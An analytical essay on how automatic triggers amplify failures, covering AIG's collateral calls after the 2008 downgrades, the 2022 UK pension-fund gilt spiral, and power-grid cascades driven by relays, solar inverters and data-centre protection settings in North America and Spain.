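American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets. One of its subsidiaries sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on bonds. The most troublesome swaps covered $78 billion of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of other debts, many of them mortgages. AIG would have to pay if these securities defaulted, but many of its contracts also required it to post collateral once the securities' market value fell far enough.

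*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) describes some of the terms as they stood in December 2007. AIG had insured $17.09 billion of securities for Goldman Sachs and owed collateral only for falls in value beyond 4%, as long as its rating stayed in the AA range. For Société Générale, which had $18.64 billion insured, the threshold was 8%, and it shrank as AIG's rating fell. The Royal Bank of Scotland's contracts had no threshold, so AIG had to post collateral for any fall.

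A collateral threshold is in effect an unsecured loan. If the insured securities have lost $1 billion in value and AIG doesn't have to post any collateral, its trading partner is lending it $1 billion. When AIG is downgraded, it has to post collateral for that amount.

On 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three main agencies downgraded AIG. According to ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008), S&P cut its rating from AA− to A− and Moody's cut its own from Aa3 to A2. McDonald and Paulson use figures from the official US inquiry into the financial crisis to show the effect on AIG's riskiest swaps (running totals, in billions of dollars):

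| 2008 | Demanded by Goldman Sachs | Demanded by Société Générale | Demanded by all partners | Posted by AIG | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 7.5 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 12 September | 9.0 | 4.3 | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 September | 10.1 | 9.8 | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| 16 September | 10.1 | 9.8 | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

Collateral demands rose by $8.6 billion between Friday and Monday. McDonald and Paulson attribute the rise to the rating triggers, but the contract terms suggest that the triggers explain only part of it. Removing Société Générale's 8% threshold would have added at most $1.5 billion to its demands, which rose by $5.5 billion. Lower valuations of the insured securities, or changes in the terms since December, may account for the rest.

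ProPublica reports a larger figure, $14.5 billion, for the collateral AIG had to raise because of the downgrade. Part of the difference probably comes from other contracts. AIG had warned in August that a downgrade could also trigger demands under its guaranteed investment agreements, many of them with municipalities.

S&P downgraded AIG partly because the company had become less able to meet additional collateral needs, and the downgrade then increased those needs. This is good evidence of a feedback loop, but S&P also cited growing losses on mortgages, so it might have cut the rating even without the triggers.

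AIG was also losing cash in another business, which lent out bonds belonging to its life insurance companies, took cash as security, and put much of that cash into investments tied to mortgages. The borrowers could soon return the bonds and ask for their cash back, and on 15 September alone AIG had to pay out $5.2 billion. McDonald and Paulson compare this to a bank run. Customers who expect others to withdraw their money have good reason to go first, even without a rating trigger.

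The Federal Reserve rescued AIG on 16 September with a loan of up to $85 billion. AIG's executives had argued that its mortgage investments would pay in full if it could wait for the market to recover. McDonald and Paulson found that some of those investments had permanently lost principal by October 2014. The collateral calls made AIG run out of cash quickly, but it also ultimately lost more than $30 billion on the swaps and at least $21 billion on lending out bonds.

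### Can a rating cause the default it predicts?

When a downgrade would itself weaken a borrower, it is hard for a rating agency to decide whether the rating should reflect that risk. S&P wrote in December 2001, "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". But an agency that ignored the triggers would give the same rating to two otherwise identical firms, even if a downgrade would cause only one of them to fail.

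*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso 2011, published in a journal in 2013) models this problem. A firm pays more interest when its rating is lower, and its shareholders stop paying when keeping the firm alive is no longer worth the cost. The rating agency wants only to be accurate. A low rating raises interest costs, so the shareholders stop paying sooner and default becomes more likely, which makes the rating accurate. A high rating would also be accurate, because lower interest costs make the firm more likely to survive.

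In one of Manso's examples, the firm's cash flow varies around a long-run average of 1 a year. The firm pays after-tax interest of 0.75 with a high rating and 1.3 with a low one. Bankruptcy would destroy 20% of its value. The expected cost of bankruptcy is close to zero when the agency is lenient and about 10% of the value of the firm's assets when the agency is tough. The ratings correctly predict the risk of default in both cases.

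A small piece of bad news can also rule out the lenient outcome. The agency then lowers the rating, which raises the firm's costs and justifies another cut. The rating may fall several notches, or the firm may default at once. S&P called this the "credit cliff".

The result depends on how the firm's cash flow behaves. In the example, cash flow tends to return to its average after a bad year, so a firm that survives the year will probably recover. When Manso instead assumes that cash flow has no average to return to, only one set of ratings can be accurate, even though interest still depends on the rating. A rating trigger therefore makes a self-fulfilling default possible in only some of the firms that have one.

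It also matters which rating a contract uses when agencies disagree. In Manso's model, if two agencies compete to be accurate, only the tough outcome is possible when contracts use the lower rating, and only the lenient outcome when they use the higher. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

Manso suggests that rating agencies should care a little about the borrower's survival, and argues that a small, regular fee from the borrower would achieve this. Manso acknowledges that a larger fee could tempt agencies to inflate their customers' ratings, and cites evidence that agencies gave overly good ratings to large issuers of mortgage securities.

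The model also leaves out much of the case for triggers. It treats the firm's cash flow as given, so the threat of higher interest can't make managers more careful. Manso accepts that a tough rating agency might be better if the threat did have that effect. Borrowers also gain from agreeing to triggers, because a firm that expects to stay healthy can show its confidence by accepting a penalty if its credit worsens. IJGlobal's *Credit crisis* adds that triggers have protected creditors in many cases.

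AIG's history suggests this discipline can be weak. Rating agencies downgraded it twice in 2005, yet it sold more than half of its credit default swaps after that. Its managers thought losses were very unlikely, so a penalty for losses probably didn't worry them much.

### The same spiral without ratings

In September 2022, collateral calls threatened many British pension schemes without any downgrade. The schemes had promised to pay pensions decades into the future, and the present value of those promises rises when interest rates fall. To offset that increase, many schemes used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed money to buy long-term UK government bonds, or gilts, whose prices also rise when interest rates fall.

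Suppose a scheme puts 100 into such a fund, which borrows another 200 and buys 300 of gilts. If yields (the annual return on the bonds) rise by one percentage point, long gilts might lose 18% of their value. The fund now holds 246 of gilts and still owes 200, so its capital has fallen from 100 to 46. To bring its gilt holdings back to three times its capital, it can hold only 138 and must sell 108, unless the scheme sends more money. These sales lower gilt prices and raise yields, which leads to more collateral calls, as in the loss spiral of firms under value-at-risk limits.

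The scheme may be no worse off, because higher yields also reduce the value of its pension promises, but it can't post that reduction as collateral.

On 23 September the UK government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from under 4% to about 5% in less than a week. Some large schemes could supply cash quickly, but funds shared by many small schemes had to collect it from each one, which could take longer than their lenders would wait. On 28 September the Bank of England said it would buy long-term gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank had bought £19.3 billion of gilts by 14 October, when the programme ended.

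Bank of England staff later estimated that forced selling caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices. The sudden recovery fits this estimate but doesn't prove it, because a promise of large purchases would raise prices even without forced sellers. The tax plans and expectations of higher interest rates could have caused the rest of the fall.

### Making the demands survivable

Lenders and investors can't prepare for triggers they don't know about. Moody's found that companies had disclosed only 22.5% of their triggers in filings with the US securities regulator, and only 6% of the trigger effects that required collateral. Some companies learned of their own triggers while answering Moody's questions. Awareness was limited in Europe too, according to The Global Treasurer's *Rating Triggers Widely Used In Europe But Overall Awareness Is Limited* (2002), which reports a similar survey of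 345 companies.

Moody's responded by treating a refusal to disclose as a bad sign and by testing whether companies with dangerous triggers could survive them. To pass, a company had to be able to repay everything that a downgrade would make due, without using credit lines that the downgrade would close. The test encourages firms to hold enough cash, but Manso warns that a firm might fail it and be downgraded even though it would have survived if the agency had left its rating alone.

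Some companies, including Dynegy and El Paso, refinanced debts to remove dangerous clauses. Others found this hard. Northern Border Partners would have had to offer to buy back $475 million of notes if it lost its investment-grade rating, but the offer would have put it in default on a bank loan. To remove the conflict, it would have had to renegotiate the loan, which it considered too expensive.

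Spreading the demands over several downgrades also helps. If the firm with 3 in cash had to post 2 after each of three further downgrades, instead of 6 after one, it could meet the next demand and would have time to find more money, though it would still need that money eventually. AIG's contracts with the Royal Bank of Scotland went further. They tied collateral to the value of the securities from the start, so there was no threshold for a downgrade to remove.

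Regulators have since made that arrangement common. International rules phased in from 2016 require large financial firms to exchange collateral for most privately negotiated derivatives as their value changes, with no unsecured threshold. Banks must also hold enough liquid assets to meet the collateral calls that a three-notch downgrade would trigger under their contracts. S&P cut AIG's rating by three notches, but the bank rule would not have covered AIG because it was an insurer.

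Adjusting collateral daily as prices change avoids a sudden large demand at a downgrade, but it requires cash whenever prices move sharply, as the pension schemes found in 2022. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee therefore recommended in March 2023 that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, with a further margin for everyday needs. Regulators in Ireland and Luxembourg, where many of the funds are based, set a minimum of 3 points in 2024. If a rise of 2.5 points cuts the value of a fund's gilts by 40%, the fund can start with gilts worth at most 2.5 times its capital, compared with three times in the example.

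Such a buffer prevents forced sales only if the fund can use it. A manager who has to restore the full buffer immediately after every fall will still sell into a falling market, though from a safer starting point. In January 2025 the Bank of England also opened a facility that can lend cash to pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds against their gilts during severe market stress, so that they can meet collateral calls without selling.

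## Why do relays that protect power lines spread blackouts?

When a power line disconnects, its current shifts directly onto other lines, whereas collateral calls spread losses mainly through falling prices. A line has to disconnect when it has a fault, or short circuit, such as when a tree touches the wire. Relays at each end of the line measure its voltage and current. If the readings point to a fault, the relays open circuit breakers, which are switches that can interrupt very large currents. This can take less than a tenth of a second. Most faults are temporary, so breakers often close again automatically and lock open only if the fault persists.

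Operators have little control over where the current goes next. It divides among all the available paths, and most of it takes those with the lowest impedance (opposition to alternating current). When a breaker disconnects one path, the current shifts to the remaining lines whether or not they have the capacity for it.

On 9 November 1965, a backup relay opened one of five lines that carried power from a generating plant in Ontario towards Toronto. The line had no fault, but its load had risen above the relay's threshold of 375 megawatts (MW), which the operating staff didn't know about. If the five lines were sharing the load equally, losing one would have raised the load on each of the others to about 470 MW. All four tripped within 2.5 seconds, and the power swings that followed blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage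 Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which also reviews earlier blackouts, 30 million people lost power, some for 13 hours. In response, the industry set up NERC, now North America's grid reliability organisation.

### How a relay estimates distance

A relay that trips at a fixed load can't distinguish a busy line from a faulty one. The distance relay, the most common type on transmission lines, instead divides the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the apparent impedance drops. Each kilometre of wire adds about the same impedance, so the apparent impedance also indicates how far away the fault is.

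Suppose a line is 100 km long, has an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre and normally has 200,000 volts between each wire and the ground. A fault 50 km away might cut the voltage at the relay to 100,000 volts and raise the current to 5,000 amps. Dividing the voltage by the current gives 20 ohms, which is the impedance of 50 km of line.

A distance relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers the first 80% of the line, and the relay trips immediately for a fault there. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, and the relay trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end as a backup in case a relay or breaker on the next line fails. The relay waits one or two seconds before tripping for a fault in zone 3, to give that equipment time to act first. In the example, zone 1 would end at 32 ohms and zone 3 might end at 88 ohms, or 220 km.

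At that distance, a fault and a heavy load can look alike:

| What is happening | Voltage | Current (amps) | Apparent impedance | Apparent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 50 km away | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 ohms | 50 km |
| Fault 200 km away | 160,000 | 2,000 | 80 ohms | 200 km |
| No fault, line at its full rating | 200,000 | 2,000 | 100 ohms | 250 km |
| No fault, 20% overload, voltage 10% low | 180,000 | 2,400 | 75 ohms | 188 km |

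The distant fault draws no more current than a healthy line at its full rating, so only the lower voltage distinguishes it. In the last row, the line has no fault, but its apparent impedance is well inside zone 3. If the impedance stays there for a couple of seconds, the relay disconnects the line.

Real relays have some protection against this error. Voltage and current alternate. During a fault the current lags well behind the voltage, while ordinary load current is nearly in step with it. Engineers can therefore give relays a shorter reach for current that is nearly in step with the voltage. This helps less when the line carries a lot of reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in equipment, because the load current then lags further behind.

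### An afternoon without alarms

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost a large generator at 13:31. At 14:14 its control room's alarm software stopped working, and the operators did not begin to suspect this for more than 90 minutes. MISO, the regional coordinator, should have warned them, but one of its analysts had switched off the automatic trigger for its monitoring software while fixing an error and forgotten to switch it back on.

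FirstEnergy then lost three 345,000-volt lines:

| Time | Line | Load as a share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

None of the three lines was overloaded. Each touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. NERC's investigation describes the losses as common-mode failures due to unchecked tree growth, which seems right about the cause. Star–South Canton had already touched a tree at 14:27, before the other two failed, and had closed again. The sequence still resembles a cascade because each loss put more current on the other lines, and wires sag as they heat up. The extra current may have determined when the second and third lines failed.

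Power then shifted to FirstEnergy's smaller 138,000-volt lines, and sixteen of them eventually also failed. One, Dale–West Canton, carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55.

Until then, FirstEnergy could have stopped the blackout by cutting off some of its customers. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimates that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron would have been enough. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 MW the blackout eventually affected. But FirstEnergy had no automatic system for disconnecting customers, and its operators didn't realise they needed to do it.

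### From one relay to eight states and Ontario

At 16:05:57, two seconds after the Dale–West Canton line failed, a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line. This cut the last 345,000-volt route into northern Ohio from the south-east of the state. The Sammis–Star line hadn't touched anything and had no fault. Its current was about 120% of its rating and the voltage at the Star end was 91% of normal, close to the values in the last row of the earlier table. It was also carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day. The relay worked as designed, but it disconnected a line that the region badly needed.

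Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38, relays disconnected thirteen more major lines in Ohio and Michigan in the same way. Several of these relays were zone 2 relays in Michigan that their owner had set to reach far past the end of the line, as zone 3 relays do, but to trip without intentional delay. The investigators' simulations suggest that the lines linking eastern Michigan to the west and north weren't overloaded when they tripped. Low voltage or a sudden swing in power can bring the apparent impedance into a relay's zone while the load is still within the line's rating.

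The investigators concluded that commonly used relays cannot distinguish the low voltages and high currents of a cascade from those of a fault. Investors in Gennotte and Leland's model have similar trouble telling forced sales from bad news. The investigators also call the zone 2 and zone 3 relays a "common mode of failure". The relays shared a design, but their trips formed a cascade because each trip pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

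Without these relays, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for another 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something. The investigators think operators could have used that time to recognise the problem and cut demand. They conclude that the relays didn't cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it. It's convincing that the relays accelerated the blackout, but less certain that more time would have saved the grid, because FirstEnergy's operators had already missed an hour of warnings, including phone calls from neighbouring utilities and a nuclear plant.

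At 16:10:38 the last large line between northern Ohio and Pennsylvania tripped. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could now draw outside power only through Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 MW, much of it taking the long way around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania and New York. Voltages along the route dropped, and relays there began to trip too.

Generators also disconnected to protect themselves. More than 508 units shut down, but only 29 did so before the surge around the lake began. Another 50 tripped in the next seven seconds, and the remaining 84% tripped after the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of the generator trips were therefore a result of the break-up, though they made it much harder for the separated areas to recover.

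Some of these trips were probably unnecessary. Relays disconnected some generators when the voltage fell to 90% of normal, or sooner. The investigators doubted that low voltage alone endangered the machines and thought the threshold should be no higher than 80%. Other generators tripped at frequencies that their owners hadn't coordinated with automatic load-shedding, which disconnects customers when generation falls short. Load-shedding cut more than 40% of the demand served by New York City's utility, but generators kept dropping out and the city lost power. The exact role of generator settings will remain unclear, because the investigators got no useful information about why 40% of the units that went offline during or after the cascade did so.

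### Why it stopped

Relays also helped to contain the blackout. At 16:10:39 they opened two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 285 km and 333 km long. Zone 1 covers 80% of a line whatever its length, so on a very long line it covers a wide range of apparent impedances and a power swing is more likely to trip the line instantly. Opening these lines partly shielded Pennsylvania from the swings. Six seconds later, the last major link between New Jersey and New York opened, and the grid to the south and west stayed up.

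Power swings also weaken with distance, and the dense high-voltage networks in Pennsylvania and parts of Ohio could absorb more of them. Inside the separated area, most of New England kept its power because it happened to have about as much generation as demand. A smaller area with about 5,700 MW of demand, mostly in western New York, also kept its power. The cascade was over by 16:13, seven minutes after the Sammis–Star trip.

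The investigators simulated planned separations, in which each region would cut itself off before a surge arrived, and concluded that they wouldn't have worked that day. No clear signal could have triggered them in time, and the separation itself could have caused swings as damaging as the ones it was meant to stop.

### Relays with hidden defects

Most of the relays that spread the 2003 blackout operated as they were set to. Relays can also spread blackouts because of hidden defects, which have no effect until a nearby disturbance exposes them. In New York on 13 July 1977, lightning had already disconnected several lines when a surge of power reached a relay with a bent contact. The relay wrongly tripped another line, and within an hour the city was cut off and without power. On 2 July 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and a relay wrongly tripped a parallel line in response to the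 same fault. With both lines out, the remaining lines could not carry all the power from a large plant. Other relays shut down two of the plant's four units, and the resulting blackout affected 2 million people.

Hidden defects in relays are dangerous because they link failures that planners would otherwise treat as independent. Suppose each line in a region has five faults a year, and four neighbouring relays could respond wrongly to each fault. If each of those relays has a 1% chance of being defective, about 4% of faults will disconnect a second line. The chance that one of four neighbouring lines has an unrelated fault within the same ten minutes is about 0.04%. In this example, a 1% defect rate makes losing two lines together about a hundred times more likely.

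Protection contributed to all six earlier North American blackouts that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force summarized, and it malfunctioned or was wrongly applied in four. Relays tripped equipment wrongly in New York in 1977 and in the western blackouts of July and August 1996. In the western blackout of 1982, automatic schemes meant to split the grid into two planned areas acted late or not as planned, and the grid broke into four. In 1965 and 1998, relays disconnected heavily loaded lines. These cases give a rough idea of how often protection makes a large disturbance worse.

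But these six cases are a poor guide to ordinary disturbances, because the list includes only disturbances that became large and leaves out all the times a relay cleared a fault and nobody noticed. Hauer and Dagle (1999), in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events*, examined eleven major disturbances and listed relays and their coordination among the recurring factors. Their review is also evidence that relays matter in major disturbances, but it can't show how often relays turn a minor disturbance into a major one.

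### How far should a relay reach?

After 2003, regulators required relays to tolerate more load. NERC's *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008) introduced a test that owners must apply with the voltage at 85% of normal and the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees. Owners can choose among thirteen criteria. Under the first, as NERC later worded it, a relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating. The relay must still protect the grid from all faults.

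NERC's *Standard PRC-023-2* (2011) applies to lines of 200,000 volts and above, and to smaller circuits that regional planners identify as important. A more recent version, *PRC-023-6*, keeps the 150% threshold and test conditions.

For the 100 km line in the earlier example, 150% of the rating is 3,000 amps and 85% of the voltage is 170,000 volts, which gives an apparent impedance of 57 ohms. The relay's reach for current lagging by 30 degrees would have to be shorter than 57 ohms, down from the 88 assumed earlier. An 88-ohm reach wasn't unusual. The Michigan zone 2 relays that tripped in 2003 had that setting, and the company that maintained them cut it to 55 ohms soon after the blackout.

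With a relay setting that met this standard, Sammis–Star would probably have stayed connected at 120% of its rating. That percentage uses FirstEnergy's rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of the total flow, including reactive power). FirstEnergy's neighbours and the regional coordinators used an emergency rating of 1,076, which puts the line at about 146%, only just below the threshold. The standard might also have helped less with lines that tripped later. One important line in Ohio tripped with the voltage at 80% of normal, which is lower than the test requires relays to tolerate.

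The standard also deals with steady overloads better than with the rapid power swings that tripped lines after 16:10:38. When the US energy regulator, FERC, approved the first version in March 2010, it told NERC to develop a separate standard for stable power swings, according to FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*.

Shortening a relay's reach may let a distant fault continue if the relay or breaker closest to the fault fails. Excessive current can melt aluminium wires, and running at the wrong frequency can break a turbine's blades. Nobody knows how much damage the relays prevented on 14 August, but a generator that disconnects before it is damaged can help to restart the grid. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and would probably have waited longer if the generators had stayed connected and been wrecked.

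## What happens when thousands of devices share one trip setting?

Engineers choose a relay's settings for the line it protects, but a manufacturer may ship a hundred thousand solar inverters with identical settings. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid and disconnects the panels if the grid's voltage or frequency leaves a set range. Grid operators don't notice when one rooftop system switches off, but when hundreds of thousands switch off at the same threshold, the effect is like losing several large power stations at once.

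### Solar inverters in Germany and California

European grids run at 50 hertz (cycles per second). The frequency rises when generators produce more power than customers use, and falls when they produce less. German rules once required small solar installations to disconnect as soon as the frequency passed 50.2 hertz. This made sense for a single installation, because cutting generation reduces a surplus. But FNN, the German body that sets technical rules for grids, counted about 315,000 installations that needed new settings (*Study on the 50.2Hz problem*, 2011). Together they could produce about 9 gigawatts (GW), an average of 29 kilowatts each.

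Continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to replace a sudden loss of about 3 GW. Suppose that on a sunny day a surplus of 2 GW pushes the frequency to 50.2 hertz. If 9 GW of solar power then disconnects, the surplus becomes a shortage of 7 GW, more than twice the reserve. This would be common-mode triggering rather than a cascade, because each trip lowers the frequency and so removes the reason for further trips. The inverters all disconnect anyway because they act before the frequency has had time to fall.

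One remedy was to give different types of inverter different thresholds. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.2 hertz, each rise of 0.1 hertz disconnects 0.9 GW. The 2 GW surplus is gone at about 50.4 hertz, and the other 7 GW stays connected. FNN also considered having each inverter reduce its output gradually as the frequency rose. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that this gradual reduction has been compulsory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018.

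Changing the setting in existing installations was slow. The German government ordered the refit in 2012, and by August 2014 about 200,000 installations had new settings, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). Network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part, which caused delays.

Germany changed its inverters before they could cause a blackout, but California found a similar problem only after solar plants shut down. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused short circuits on transmission lines in the south of the state. Relays cleared each fault in a fraction of a second, but after one fault about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped. NERC's investigation found that inverters producing roughly 700 MW had miscalculated the frequency because the fault briefly distorted the voltage wave. They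 calculated a frequency below 57 hertz and tripped at once, although the true frequency stayed close to the normal 60. Most of the others stopped because the voltage had briefly left its normal range. A low-frequency threshold of 57 hertz was reasonable, but the inverters also needed a delay long enough for a false reading to pass.

### Six voltage dips in Virginia

Data centres also have automatic equipment that can disconnect them from the grid. On the evening of 10 July 2024, the grid in Virginia lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand during a fault on a single 230,000-volt line. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centres' own protection and controls caused the entire loss.

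The trouble began when a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to the ground, failed and caused a permanent short circuit. The breakers opened and then automatically closed again, in case the fault had gone. Each end of the line made three attempts. The first pair of attempts coincided, while the later ones were a few seconds apart, so the area had six voltage dips:

| Dip | Cause | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (thousandths of a second) |
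|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original fault | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | Both ends close | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | First end closes again | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | Second end closes again | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | First end's last attempt | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | Second end's last attempt | 81.7 | 59 |

During these dips the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres handle such dips with uninterruptible power supplies, which keep the computers and cooling running on stored energy. Many of these systems use batteries and return the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Others use a spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to return their load to the grid by hand.

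Some of the data centres also counted dips. Typically, if three occurred within a minute, the whole load moved to backup power and stayed there until somebody reconnected it. This is a reasonable precaution for one building, since repeated dips may precede a longer outage and the batteries last only long enough to start a generator.

The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW disconnected from the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. The line's reclosing sequence and the counters each worked as intended, but nobody had designed them to work together. With the typical counter setting, a delay of just over a minute before the line's second pair of reclosing attempts would have prevented the disconnection, because no single minute would then have contained three dips. NERC therefore asks grid operators to consider such customers when they set up automatic reclosing.

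The grid handled the loss easily. Frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz. Voltage climbed to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage.

### Two waves in July 2026

A much larger loss followed two years later, on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, the relays cleared the fault properly. Even so, data centres drawing 2,970 MW moved to backup power. The voltage then rose, and a second group drawing 1,099 MW disconnected.

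The first wave looks like common-mode triggering, because the same dip in voltage would still have disconnected half of those data centres if the other half had stayed connected. The second wave was a cascade, if the preliminary account from Dominion, the local utility, is right. When the first group disconnected, less power flowed through the lines, which raised the voltage and caused the second group to disconnect. The second group might have stayed connected if more of the first group had.

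The second wave was 37% of the size of the first. If the loop gain had stayed at 0.37, further waves would have brought the total to about 4,700 MW, but PJM puts it at about 3,800 MW and doesn't mention a third wave. Perhaps few of the remaining data centres had thresholds just above the voltage already reached, or operators lowered the voltage in time. The two reported waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than PJM's total, so some load may have returned between them, or Dominion and PJM may have measured it differently.

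PJM brought the frequency and the balance of supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the event did not significantly affect reliability. But it was two and a half times the size of the losses in July 2024 and February 2025, which were about 1,500 MW each. Making data centres more tolerant of high voltage would have helped only with the second wave, whereas making them less sensitive to dips would have reduced both, because a smaller first wave would have raised the voltage less.

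### Why data centres disconnect so readily

Switching to battery power costs a data centre's owner almost nothing, while losing power to a rack of servers can be very expensive. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, makes this argument in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Companies chose the settings that trigger the switch when data centres were too small to matter to the grid, then copied the designs from campus to campus. A data centre's records for 22 July would probably show a successful switch to batteries and no interruption to customers.

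Savalia also lists the drawbacks of staying connected. A disturbance would reach further into the building than current designs allow. Owners would have to test live equipment at voltages 10% above and below normal and share their protection settings with grid planners. Some power supplies would need new software from the manufacturer, some sites would need physical changes that take years, and some existing equipment can't stay connected through a disturbance.

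These are good reasons to give data centres time to adapt and to let them protect their servers during a dip, but weaker reasons for them to stay off the grid for hours afterwards. A power supply that runs on its batteries for a tenth of a second and then returns the load to the grid protects the servers nearly as well and disturbs the grid much less. Savalia wants owners to scrap the dip counters, and asks utilities in return to publish the reclosing sequences on lines that serve data centres, which owners need in order to choose compatible settings.

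Disclosing their trip settings to grid planners may also help owners, because planners otherwise have to assume the worst. In Texas, if a facility's settings are in doubt, planners are told to assume that it will trip when the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it won't reconnect. All six dips in July 2024 were deeper and longer than that.

ESIG, an organisation of grid engineers, compares the data centres' behaviour to that of generators in the 2003 North American blackout, where each generator's settings made sense on their own. The comparison is fair for the settings, but the data centres have so far disconnected from otherwise healthy grids. Nobody knows how the same settings would affect a grid already close to collapse.

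### How trips raised the voltage in Spain

In Virginia the voltage rose because customers disconnected, but in Spain on 28 April 2025 it rose because generators did. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains this through reactive power. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. A transmission line absorbs it when heavily loaded but produces it when lightly loaded, raising the voltage.

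Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power, which lowers voltage, in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 if it cut its output to 50 MW, and none if it tripped. Voltage would then rise, and it would rise further because the lines that carried the plant's power would be less loaded. A plant that controls voltage would instead absorb more as the voltage rose. Portugal required its wind and solar plants to do this, and it had no voltage problem of its own until the trouble spread from Spain.

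In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid twice swung back and forth for several minutes. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain, which raised the voltage because each line then carried less power. They had also disconnected some of the reactors that lower the voltage, because it had been low during the swings.

The voltage was back within its normal range by 12:32. Over the next minute, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and so absorbed less reactive power. Small wind and solar units also cut their output or disconnected. The ENTSO-E Expert Panel and Power Magazine describe the rest of the sequence:

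| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants producing 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants producing 928 MW disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load-shedding starts |
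| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, trips |

The losses grew at each of the first three steps, as they would in a runaway cascade, but we can't calculate a loop gain from the increase because so many of the trips are unexplained. No generators disconnected in Portugal until 12:33:18.

The load-shedding, a safeguard against low frequency, worked as planned but made matters worse. The customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, and supplying them had kept the lines loaded. Bialek notes that disconnecting them raised the already high voltage further, which led more generators to trip.

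### Which trips broke the rules?

At least ten disconnections did not comply with the applicable requirements, according to T&D World. The faults included low thresholds and missing delays, and the trade publication Digital Substation reports that some units also measured the voltage in the wrong place, away from their grid connection.

But even generators with correct settings could disconnect at voltages close to the grid's upper limit. The main European limit for this part of the grid is 420 kilovolts (kV), but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within Spain's limit at a voltage where some generators were allowed to disconnect.

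The first Badajoz trip shows how hard it can be to judge whether a single trip was justified. The grid voltage was measured at 435.4 kV at the time, just above the lower of the two limits. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that this reading may already have included the effect of the trip, because of how the instruments calculate and time their measurements. The voltage before the trip could have been lower, which would make the trip harder to justify.

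Red Eléctrica runs Spain's transmission grid, so it has an interest in who is blamed. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), it blamed generators that disconnected when they shouldn't have and conventional power plants that failed to control the voltage. The expert panel confirmed parts of this account. Several large conventional generators reached their required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time, though the rules set no financial penalty for falling short. But the panel also pointed to the wide voltage range, the manually operated reactors and the fixed-proportion rule for renewable plants, none of which the generators chose.

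The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. This is good evidence against the popular explanation that too few of these machines were running. The simulations are less informative about exactly how each trip led to the next, because grid operators had almost no data on the smallest solar units.

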